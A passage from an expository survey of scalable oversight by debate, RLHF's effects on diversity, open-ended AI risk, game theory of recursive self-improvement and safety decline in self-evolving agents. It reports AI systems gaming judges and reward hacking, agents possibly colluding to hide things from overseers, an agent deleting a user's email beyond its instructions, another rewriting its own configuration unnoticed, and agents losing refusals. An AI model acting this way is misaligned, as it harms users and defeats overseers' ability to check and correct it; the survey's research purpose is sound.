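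Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Akbir Khan of UCL led the project. John Hughes (not the Hughes who helped define open-endedness) ran the experiments with model judges, and Dan Valentine ran those with human judges. Both were at MATS, a research training programme, and Hughes was also at the company Speechmatics. Laura Ruis, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel were also at UCL, and the other authors were at Anthropic, Redwood Research or FAR AI.

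The questions were about science fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long (perhaps 5,000 words). Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, each using at most 150 words a round. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that actually appeared in it. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, but not the story.

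For comparison, the researchers used a format called consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. A third group of judges had no help.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Without help, the model judges did no better than chance. A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, and debate closed a little over three-fifths of the gap between the two. Human judges also had a good sense of when to trust a debate. They were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and got 94% of those right. Letting people question the debaters didn't help, which surprised the researchers.

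### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters mislead judges more often. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, then used the version rated most likely to win over a judge. The model that rated the versions had no access to the story or the right answer, so the procedure selected only for persuasiveness.

The researchers rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is d points ahead wins with probability

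1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Each debater got one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge is right whenever the copy defending the correct answer wins, so accuracy depends on the difference between the two ratings. An accuracy of 76% means the rating for correct answers is about 200 points higher. As debaters became more persuasive, this gap grew and judges became more accurate.

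Consultancy showed the reverse, as more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training already makes models good at defending correct answers, which leaves them more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Unlike a debater, a consultant who gets better at lying faces no opponent who has read the same story.

The opponent's advantage probably owes a lot to the verified quotations. The researchers point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge couldn't tell which was real. Their debaters had also had training that encourages honesty, so the result may not carry over to a deceptive model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the hope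 behind debate. But models sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the side they didn't believe.

### When the judge has the facts but lacks the skill

Someone supervising a very capable AI may have all the same documents as the AI and still not follow its reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore extended the experiment to nine sets of questions. In some, such as those about science fiction stories, the judge could not see the text. In others, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they were more capable. All the authors were at Google DeepMind.

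Debate beat consultancy in every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the more important comparison is with a judge who works alone. When the judges could not see the text, all but the weakest did better with debate than alone, though giving them the text worked better still. When the judges had all the information, debate helped little or not at all. Of the two judges that best represented a moderately weaker supervisor, one gained slightly and the other showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did better alone. More persuasive debaters still raised accuracy, but by less than in Khan's study.

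Kenton and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. A single consultant convinced the judge as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on the judge's verdicts would teach the model to repeat its mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

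In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They used programming and logic problems and hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with consultancy, the critic made the judge's verdicts significantly more accurate in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. The verdicts improved mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

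In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. The researchers also found that further rounds of argument added nothing to the first criticism. If that holds more widely, a single competent reviewer could replace much of what people call debate.

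Results with human judges are somewhat more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. They collected judgements from 507 people across their experiments. Debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Even after debate, individual accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

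Debate didn't reliably help the model judges in that study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several copies of a model discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to automate oversight.

A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this format raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones.

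### Training models through debate

In all these experiments, the researchers used debate to judge models that were already trained. The original proposal was to train models through debate, so that they learn to give answers that survive criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. They trained a model to solve the problems by reinforcement learning, with a weaker model as judge and no access to the correct answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell.

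Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic than without one, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers.

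The stability matters more than the two extra points. In mathematics, a developer with an answer key can watch accuracy and stop training at the peak. Open-ended research has no answer key, so the developer would not notice when accuracy started to fall.

The critic can also hack the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this, but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

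*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses quality-diversity search, the method behind Rainbow Teaming, to evolve debating strategies. It reports that selecting strategies for persuading a judge led to better generalisation than selecting them for correct answers.

### Human feedback and the loss of variety

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models helpful and well behaved. First, the model learns to imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer in a pair they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

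*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examines what each stage of RLHF does. Robert Kirk of UCL led the project, partly during an internship at Meta. Grefenstette was also at UCL, Jelena Luketina was at Oxford, and the other four authors, including Raileanu, were at Meta.

In the final stage, the reward for giving answer y to input x was

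R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL

RM is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the one it had after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty is there because a model that optimises too hard against a reward model starts to exploit its errors. (Another paper on the UCL DARK Lab's list of acceptances from February 2024 proposes using several reward models to reduce this problem.)

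To test generalisation, the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then gave them news articles. They also tested instruction-following models on unfamiliar requests and on requests with several steps. GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers. The RLHF models beat the models with only supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It is less clear whether they generalised better in the stricter sense of losing less quality on unfamiliar inputs. On news articles, both kinds of model lost about the same amount. The RLHF models had a clear advantage in this sense only on the requests with several steps, which differed most from the training data.

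To test diversity, the researchers had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike, as if the model had settled into a style. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in diversity in their initial tests of the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures work poorly on long answers, so the evidence for lost variety comes only from summarisation.

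A loss of variety greatly affects a search that relies on a language model for new ideas. Suppose a model can propose ten different changes to a program, all equally likely. In 16 attempts, it will propose an average of eight different changes. If training makes one change 90% likely and splits the remaining 10% among the other nine, that average falls to between two and three. The favoured change may well be the best of the ten, which is why training favoured it, but a search that depends on stepping stones also needs the unusual changes.

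Rainbow Teaming partly prevents the mutator from repeating the same kinds of prompt by having the program pick the cell before the mutator starts writing. Promptbreeder similarly varied the instructions it gave its model. Both methods impose variety from outside, but the mutator still determines what is written within those constraints.

Raising β reduced diversity in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, even though a larger β keeps the model closer to its more varied earlier version. Quality also fell, as they expected. They suspected that some trade-off between quality and diversity is unavoidable, but that existing methods could still be improved.

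Later work has studied what causes this loss of diversity and how to prevent it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity differently, so the final stage may not be the only cause. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) add diversity to the aims of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the same problem in models that learn from answers a program can check rather than from human feedback.

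The theory of why feedback training generalises is at an earlier stage. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would halve the bound. Their proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features well, but an open-ended system would eventually encounter situations that its training data don't cover.

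Kirk and colleagues suggested that supervised fine-tuning alone may be the better choice for work that needs variety, such as red teaming. This is sensible for a tool whose output goes to a safety team, but riskier for a self-improving agent, because developers also use feedback training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A developer who skips it to get more original ideas may also get an agent that is more willing to try harmful ones.

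## Why open-ended systems may be harder to keep safe

A developer who skips feedback training to keep a system's output varied and original gives up some control over the system. Ecoffet and colleagues think open-ended search involves the same trade-off on a much larger scale. They imagine two societies that both want a particular new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may see the results. The agency's restrictions will probably slow progress badly, but the free society may publish a better way to make biological weapons. Nobody knows how to organise research to get most of the benefits with little of the risk, and a program that does research poses the same problem.

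### Goals at three levels

In most machine learning, designers reward more or less what they want. Someone who wants a program that recognises tumours rewards it for recognising tumours. In an open-ended search, the designer usually rewards something else, in the hope that it will eventually lead to useful results. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels at which goals can differ:

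- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, which normally includes that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn.

Their example is biological evolution, treated as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewards survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with that goal. It still produced intelligent animals, and these animals have incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire. For most of human history, these desires led fairly reliably to survival and children. Now many people die of obesity, and contraception lets people have sex without reproducing.

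Both gaps also occur in ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot vacuum that punctures its own bag exploits a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, and the mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese has acquired the wrong agent incentives. Open-ended systems differ in degree, because it is harder to foresee what their objectives will lead to. A designer can read a reward for recognising tumours and judge whether it matches the goal, but nobody would have predicted hospitals or wars from the objective "survive and reproduce".

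Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that the designer of an open-ended search may want its agents to outgrow their incentives. They reason that nearly everything people value, such as love, justice and creativity, goes beyond what evolution selected for, and that a society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would get rid of it. Most safety researchers would find this argument uncomfortable, because much safety work tries to keep an agent's goals close to the ones its designer specified.

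Humanity's departure from evolution gives little reason to expect that a similar departure by open-ended AI would be good. People judge humanity's departure by human values, which it helped to form, so they were always likely to approve of it. Ecoffet and colleagues also accept that the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any ability could pursue almost any goal, however pointless, has fairly strong philosophical support. They suggest that capable agents might arrive at moral judgements like ours if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are objectively correct, but they leave that question open.

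The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The fox breeders could look at each animal and choose the tamest, but nobody had that kind of control over how an ecosystem would respond to toads. This suggests that it may be easier to shape the products of an open-ended process one at a time than to predict what the process will do.

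One experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues propose would directly measure how predictable a search is. A researcher runs the search for a while, copies its complete state and continues each copy with different random numbers. If the copies all end up with similar kinds of agents, designers can hope to predict the general outcome even when they can't predict the details. Another proposal uses a grid of categories, like the one in Rainbow Teaming, and marks some cells as forbidden. The search has to fill the permitted cells with good solutions without ever finding a good one for a forbidden cell. Their 2020 paper made few firm recommendations because they thought there was too little evidence.

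### People and AI building on each other's work

Hughes and colleagues look at a larger process, in which people and AI systems keep building on each other's discoveries. They list five places where it can fail:

- AI systems may create dangerous knowledge, or take harmful actions while pursuing the wrong goal. The danger is greater if a system acts on its discoveries immediately.
- People may not understand what the systems have created well enough to oversee them.
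- People may be unable to guide the systems, which often have no clear objective to adjust. A system let loose on all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems.
- Society may adapt too slowly, or feedback loops may run out of control, as in a stock market flash crash.
- The whole may fail even if every part is safe. For example, two open-ended systems might interact in a way that stops both from producing anything new, just when society needs new solutions.

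They call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building, because a system that people can neither understand nor direct is useless as well as unsafe. The definition of open-endedness partly supports this view. If people can no longer learn from a system's artifacts, the system is no longer open-ended for them. Researchers who want systems to be open-ended for humans therefore have a reason besides safety to keep humans informed.

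This reason is weaker than it looks, because people can profit from things they don't understand. A company can sell a drug that works for unknown reasons, and a mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof that nobody has read. A system can also keep running after it stops meeting a definition. Learnability requires only that observers get better at predicting artifacts by whatever measure they chose, so a bank could get better at predicting a system's fraudulent emails without being able to stop them. The minimum specifications are a sensible standard for builders to adopt, but builders can make useful systems without meeting them.

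Hughes and colleagues also doubt that anyone can foresee every failure. They want the combined system of people and AI to adapt to new safety problems and become stronger as a result. That would work for failures that people notice and can recover from.

### From novelty to harm

*Position*, a conference paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), argues more formally that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI. It names seven risks: unpredictability, loss of control in exchange for creativity, misalignment, poor traceability, wasted resources, harm to society, and unavoidable trade-offs. These vary a lot in seriousness. The example of wasted resources is FunSearch, a program that needed about a million iterations to discover a better rule for packing items into containers, but a lot of other research is expensive too.

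The argument that open-ended systems are unpredictable starts from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which measures novelty relative to an observer who has stopped learning. An overseer who keeps learning may find the same system much easier to predict.

We can infer little about such an overseer from the definition, as changing the step lengths in the coin-tossing walk shows. Suppose the walker still steps forward or back at random, but step k has a variance of vₖ. The expected squared error is the total variance of the steps the observer hasn't seen, so novelty and learnability hold as long as every step has some variance. The table gives the expected error in predicting the walker's position at step 100.

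| Variance of step k | Observer who stopped at step 10 | Observer who watched until step 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 2.26 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 2k − 1 | 9,900 | 199 |

All three walks are open-ended. For an overseer who keeps watching, the next step gets easier to predict in the top row, stays equally hard in the middle row and gets harder in the bottom row. The definition is therefore a reason not to test a system once and rely on the result forever, but it does not show that continuous oversight must fail.

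Real overseers are somewhere between these two observers. Someone who examines every fiftieth artifact falls behind for 49 artifacts at a time. Learning from an artifact after it appears is also too late if it has already done irreversible damage.

Sheth and colleagues then restate novelty in terms of probability. They argue that if the observer's expected loss is higher for a later artifact, the observer's model must on average give that artifact a lower probability. For a single prediction this is true of log loss, which is −ln p when the observer gave probability p to what actually happened. It can be false for averages:

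| Probability given to what happened | Expected log loss | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 in 60% of cases, 0.1 in the rest | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The observer in the bottom row has a higher expected loss and also a higher mean probability. This is possible because a few very unexpected events raise log loss sharply but barely change the mean probability. The error does little harm to the argument, which can keep using loss. But the choice of measure matters for oversight, because a system that is usually predictable and occasionally shocking could look reassuring to an overseer who monitors mean probability.

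### When a safety certificate fails

Unpredictable artifacts are not necessarily harmful, so Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm. Let h(X_T) be the harm done by the artifact at time T, and let Mₜ be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(X_T) = E[h(X_T) | Mₜ]

and the artifact is acceptably safe if this is no more than some threshold ε. Safety certification fails if there are times t < T < T′ for which

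Rₜ(X_T) ≤ ε and Rₜ(X_T′) > ε

An open-ended system may produce an acceptable artifact and later an unacceptable one, so approving one artifact may be little evidence that later ones will be acceptable.

However, both estimates use what the observer knows at time t. Imagine an inspector who decides in January that a product due in March is safe enough and that one due in December is not. This satisfies the formula, but nothing has gone wrong. The inspector has made a useful forecast and can refuse to approve the December product. The failure that people should worry about is one in which the inspector approves the December product in January and finds out in November that it is dangerous. For some time u between t and T′, that would be

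Rₜ(X_T′) ≤ ε and Rᵤ(X_T′) > ε

Open-endedness and harm are separate properties, so connecting them requires another premise. A car with slowly wearing brakes also satisfies the original formula, since it is safe to drive next month but not in ten years, yet it is not open-ended. Conversely, an open-ended system could produce surprising and learnable theorems forever without hurting anyone.

Sheth and colleagues concede that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. They define it in the same way, with a measure of how well each artifact fits human values. Harm doesn't follow either, because h isn't part of the definition of open-endedness. The argument also needs the premise that some of the artifacts nobody can predict will be seriously harmful. This is easy to believe of an agent that designs proteins or controls a bank account, but not of a program that draws mazes.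 The artifacts' capabilities probably matter more than whether their sequence is formally open-ended.

Sheth and colleagues also say that open-ended systems, unlike ordinary ones, have no fixed objective, but the definition they adopt does not require this. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under that definition, even though its objective was always to win at Go. Arguments that depend on the absence of a fixed objective therefore apply to novelty search but not to every open-ended system.

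Their concern about traceability also depends on the system's design. They argue that small early changes can have large later effects, making results hard to reproduce or explain. But a complete record, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, can show where a behaviour came from even if rerunning the search would produce something else. Such a record helps less when it contains thousands of edits and the behaviour depends on many of them.

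### Speed, novelty and safety

The last of the seven risks is a trilemma among speed, novelty and safety. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system can't maximize all three at once, and that improving any two must make the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, a language-model agent that users can extend with skills from a public registry. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. The registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.

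This shows that OpenClaw grew faster than its security improved, but it does not show that this was unavoidable. The paper does not derive the trilemma from the definition or from anything else. The trilemma is false as a general rule, because a badly built system can be slow, repetitive and unsafe, and a better design could make it faster, less repetitive and safer.

A real trade-off does appear if the amount of oversight is fixed. Suppose a system produces n artifacts a day, each adds v to the error of an observer who isn't watching, and the overseer catches up every d days. Just before the overseer catches up, the error is about

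n × v × d

If the overseer can tolerate an error of 100, and the system produces 50 artifacts a day with v equal to 1, a review every two days is enough. If the system doubles its speed, the designer must either halve the novelty of each artifact or have the system reviewed every day. Designers have to trade speed against novelty only while d stays the same. This simple model concerns predictability rather than harm, but it suggests that developers could ease the trade-off by adding more or better oversight. They could also slow down only where mistakes are serious. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest looser limits for art and games than for medicine or robotics.

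### Agents left to regulate themselves

Some researchers hope that groups of agents will need less oversight because they will develop good behaviour by themselves. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*. They placed ten copies of the language model Claude 2.1 at a simulated cocktail party, with no assigned roles or goals. For 30 rounds, the agents invited one another to talk.

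Some of the agents then played a game in pairs. Each player starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 30%, and the players split it equally. If both put in everything, each ends up with $130. But a player gets back only 65 cents of each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

Agents that had not been to the party contributed $72.50 on average, while two pairs from the party contributed $87.80 and $97. The researchers then introduced a malicious player who gave nothing. After meeting this player, agents that had not been to the party cut their contributions to $34, and their next partners cut theirs from $80 to $27. Agents from the party cut their contributions much less, from $100 to about $80 in one group and $87 in another, and their next partners did not cut theirs at all.

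This is encouraging, but it is one party with ten agents, and the game rewards the kind of cooperation the researchers wanted to see. Agents that trust one another might also cooperate to hide something from a human overseer. Lai and colleagues warn that a trusted agent that turned malicious could do more damage than a stranger, that groups of agents might reinforce false beliefs, and that the groups' values might come to conflict with human ones. Sheth and colleagues respond to the argument for self-regulation by saying that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of safety, and that the same group dynamics can amplify failures.

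Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* and argue that self-regulation is impossible under certain conditions. They argue that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from human input and stay safe all at once. They support this trilemma with a mathematical argument, which the trilemma of speed, novelty and safety lacks.

The argument represents human standards of safety by π*, an ideal distribution over everything the agents might write. Θₜ is the state of all the agents after t rounds of training on their own output. Because the agents are isolated, each new state can depend on π* only through the state before it. A standard theorem of information theory then gives

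I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I is mutual information. Once the agents have lost information about human standards, they cannot recover it without outside help. But the sign is ≤, so the theorem doesn't show that they lose any. Agents that only taught one another chess might keep all of it.

To show an actual loss, Wang and colleagues also assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from the data, training makes the behaviour less likely. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a refusal of some unusual and dangerous request, and each round of training uses 1,000 outputs. The chance that a round contains no such refusal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If nothing similar appears in that round either, training makes the refusal less likely, and therefore more likely to be missing from the next round. Eventually the agents may stop refusing.

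Isolated agents could plausibly become less safe in this way, but the result holds only if safe behaviour becomes rare enough and the assumption about training is correct. Wang and colleagues call this decline typical in the formal part of the paper, and their argument supports that claim better than their statement elsewhere that safety is impossible.

The researchers also collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote scriptures. In a more worrying thread, some agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation and called it academic exploration. Because these posts were selected, they can't show how common such behaviour is. The agents were also influencing one another in conversation, whereas the theorem is about agents that retrain on their own output.

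The two studies are compatible, because agents can develop helpful norms over 30 rounds and still lose rare safeguards over many rounds of training. Neither study supports leaving the agents alone, since the remedy for isolation is to reintroduce information about human standards.

### The case for using open-ended search anyway

Open-ended methods can also make AI safer, as Rainbow Teaming did by finding attacks that developers could train a model to resist. Sheth and colleagues call this an important argument for open-ended methods and suggest using them for oversight and for research into how models work. But they say the risks still need to be analysed, since the mechanisms that help a system discover things can also lead to failures that are harder to predict.

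That reply is correct, but it treats very different uses alike. In Rainbow Teaming the artifacts are prompts, which a safety team can keep in a laboratory. Leaked prompts could help attackers but cannot act by themselves. An agent that rewrites its own code while connected to the internet can act by itself, and is harder to contain. The robustness argument is strongest when people can contain the artifacts, but the argument that unpredictability leads to harm is weakest in those same cases.

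A further objection is that caution could delay useful discoveries, such as new medicines. Hughes and colleagues believe that society will need open-ended discovery to manage its risks, including those from AI. If they are right, a delay could also postpone new safety methods. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want broad limits on open-ended research, and that early analysis can prevent both accidents and the excessive regulation that might follow them. They also admit that putting safety first might slow progress. Their position is not quite consistent, because elsewhere in their paper they say that developers must address the risks "preemptively before further development", which sounds like a broad limit.

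Some sceptics argue that open-ended systems may be impossible to constrain without destroying what makes them useful, so safety rules would achieve little. If so, that is at least as good a reason not to build the most dangerous systems as to build them without rules.

### Are these ordinary safety problems?

Another possible reply is that researchers already study all these problems, either as reward hacking or as continual learning, in which an agent never stops learning. Hughes and colleagues give this view some support. They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and hope that existing methods for safe exploration will help. These methods try to keep a learning agent away from dangerous actions, for example by stopping a robot before it hits a wall.

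Some of the incidents in the paper by Sheth and colleagues fit this description. In one, an OpenClaw agent was working through a user's email when the software shortened the agent's memory and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. The failure was serious but involved no novelty, and an agent doing the same dull task every day could fail in the same way.

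In another incident, which is harder to dismiss, an OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Those instructions would guide all the agent's later actions.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains why lasting changes to an agent may make safe exploration insufficient. When a robot in a simulator hits a wall, the researcher can restart the simulation, and the next attempt begins undamaged. But a self-improving agent can store the results of a failed experiment in its memories, skills or procedure for making later changes.

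Small risks to a safeguard add up when changes to an agent accumulate. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of removing a certain safeguard. If the developer restores the original agent after every change, the chance that the safeguard is missing never exceeds 0.1%. If the changes accumulate and nothing restores the safeguard, the chance after 500 changes is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The developer can avoid this by checking the agent after each change, but only if someone thought to include that safeguard in the checks.

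An agent can learn continually without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues point out that it can keep learning forever by cycling through the same few strategies, for example against an opponent who keeps switching tactics. A safety team could eventually test all of those strategies, but an open-ended system keeps producing new ones, so no list of tests would ever be complete.

The standard used to judge an agent may also change. In ordinary reward hacking, a developer can compare the agent's behaviour with a fixed idea of success. Cao and Yang think open-ended invention requires future systems that would extend their own methods of evaluation, but they warn that this would also make the systems hard to constrain. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* likewise treats reliable safety evaluation as an unsolved problem when a system and its evaluator change together. If an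 agent's safety score rises after such a change, the agent may have become safer or the evaluator may have become more lenient.

The objection therefore holds for many individual failures, and developers should try existing methods first. It is less convincing for systems that keep their changes, continue to produce new kinds of behaviour and revise their own tests. Most current systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, do only some of these things.

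### Starting when a rival may start

A developer who believes these risks are large may worry that a competitor will go ahead anyway. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to examine this worry. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players.

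If the damage adds up when both start, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's first in each cell:

| | B starts | B does not start |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A does not start | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, so A should start if r is less than 1. The same goes for B. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is more than 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1, because only then do sensible individual choices leave both players worse off. If r is 3/4, for example, both start and each loses 1/2. If r is 1/4, both start and both gain. If r is 3/2, neither has a reason to start.

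A second project may add nothing to the risk, however, if self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. Each player then gets 1 − r if both start, and the other payoffs stay the same. If r is less than 1, both players start and both benefit. If r is more than 1, there are two stable outcomes. A player who expects the other to hold back should hold back, but a player who expects the other to start may as well start too, since the damage will happen anyway.

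Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down, so the other loses nothing by lighting some too. Both would be better off if neither did. He suggests that they could both end up lighting candles out of habit, after years of lighting small ones without harm, just as AI companies are used to pushing ahead with less risky technology.

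He thinks the truth probably lies between these two extremes. If a second project adds half as much risk as the first, the payoff when both start is 1 − 1.5r. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and has the two stable outcomes of the flammable house when r is between 1 and 2.

The difference affects what any agreement between rivals must include. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by starting even if the other is certain to hold back, so the agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, each player wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable inspections might be enough.

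The model assumes that self-improvement, once started, will keep making progress, which is uncertain. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a test of whether an agent improved by this process was better at improving agents than the original, human-designed one. The result was inconclusive, with only three runs of each. Conitzer also accepts that a process of this kind might stop making progress.

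He distinguishes three possible results if it succeeds. AI might become much better at what it already does on computers, such as proving theorems and breaking into systems. It might begin to act independently in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, while still reasoning in ways people can follow. Or it might think in terms people cannot grasp, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog which country the family should move to. Its artifacts would then no longer be learnable for humans.

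Safety measures that suit one of these results may be useless for another. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so much because the participants were imagining different futures. He also doubts that people could safely leave the problem to AI that does alignment research, because building that AI would be humans' last alignment work, and they would have to get it right without understanding what they were preparing for.

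This makes r very hard to estimate, and the two players may disagree about it. Suppose a second project adds no risk, and one player believes r is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist will start regardless of what the other does. The pessimist then expects to lose 1/2 by joining and 3/2 by holding back, so starts as well.

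## What happens to safety when agents change themselves

Researchers can measure part of what Conitzer's two players disagree about by testing an agent's safety before and after it improves itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for four parts of an agent: the weights of its language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the order in which it calls models and combines their answers. They used existing self-improvement methods designed to improve performance.

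### Tests before and after self-improvement

In Absolute Zero, one of these methods, a language model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested versions built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. All of them responded less safely to harmful requests after training, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also trained 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every 10, and found that safety declined gradually.

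SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising the steps at which it recently failed. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it did neither. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and notes that the other evidence of such declines in safety comes from agents that work with text and code.

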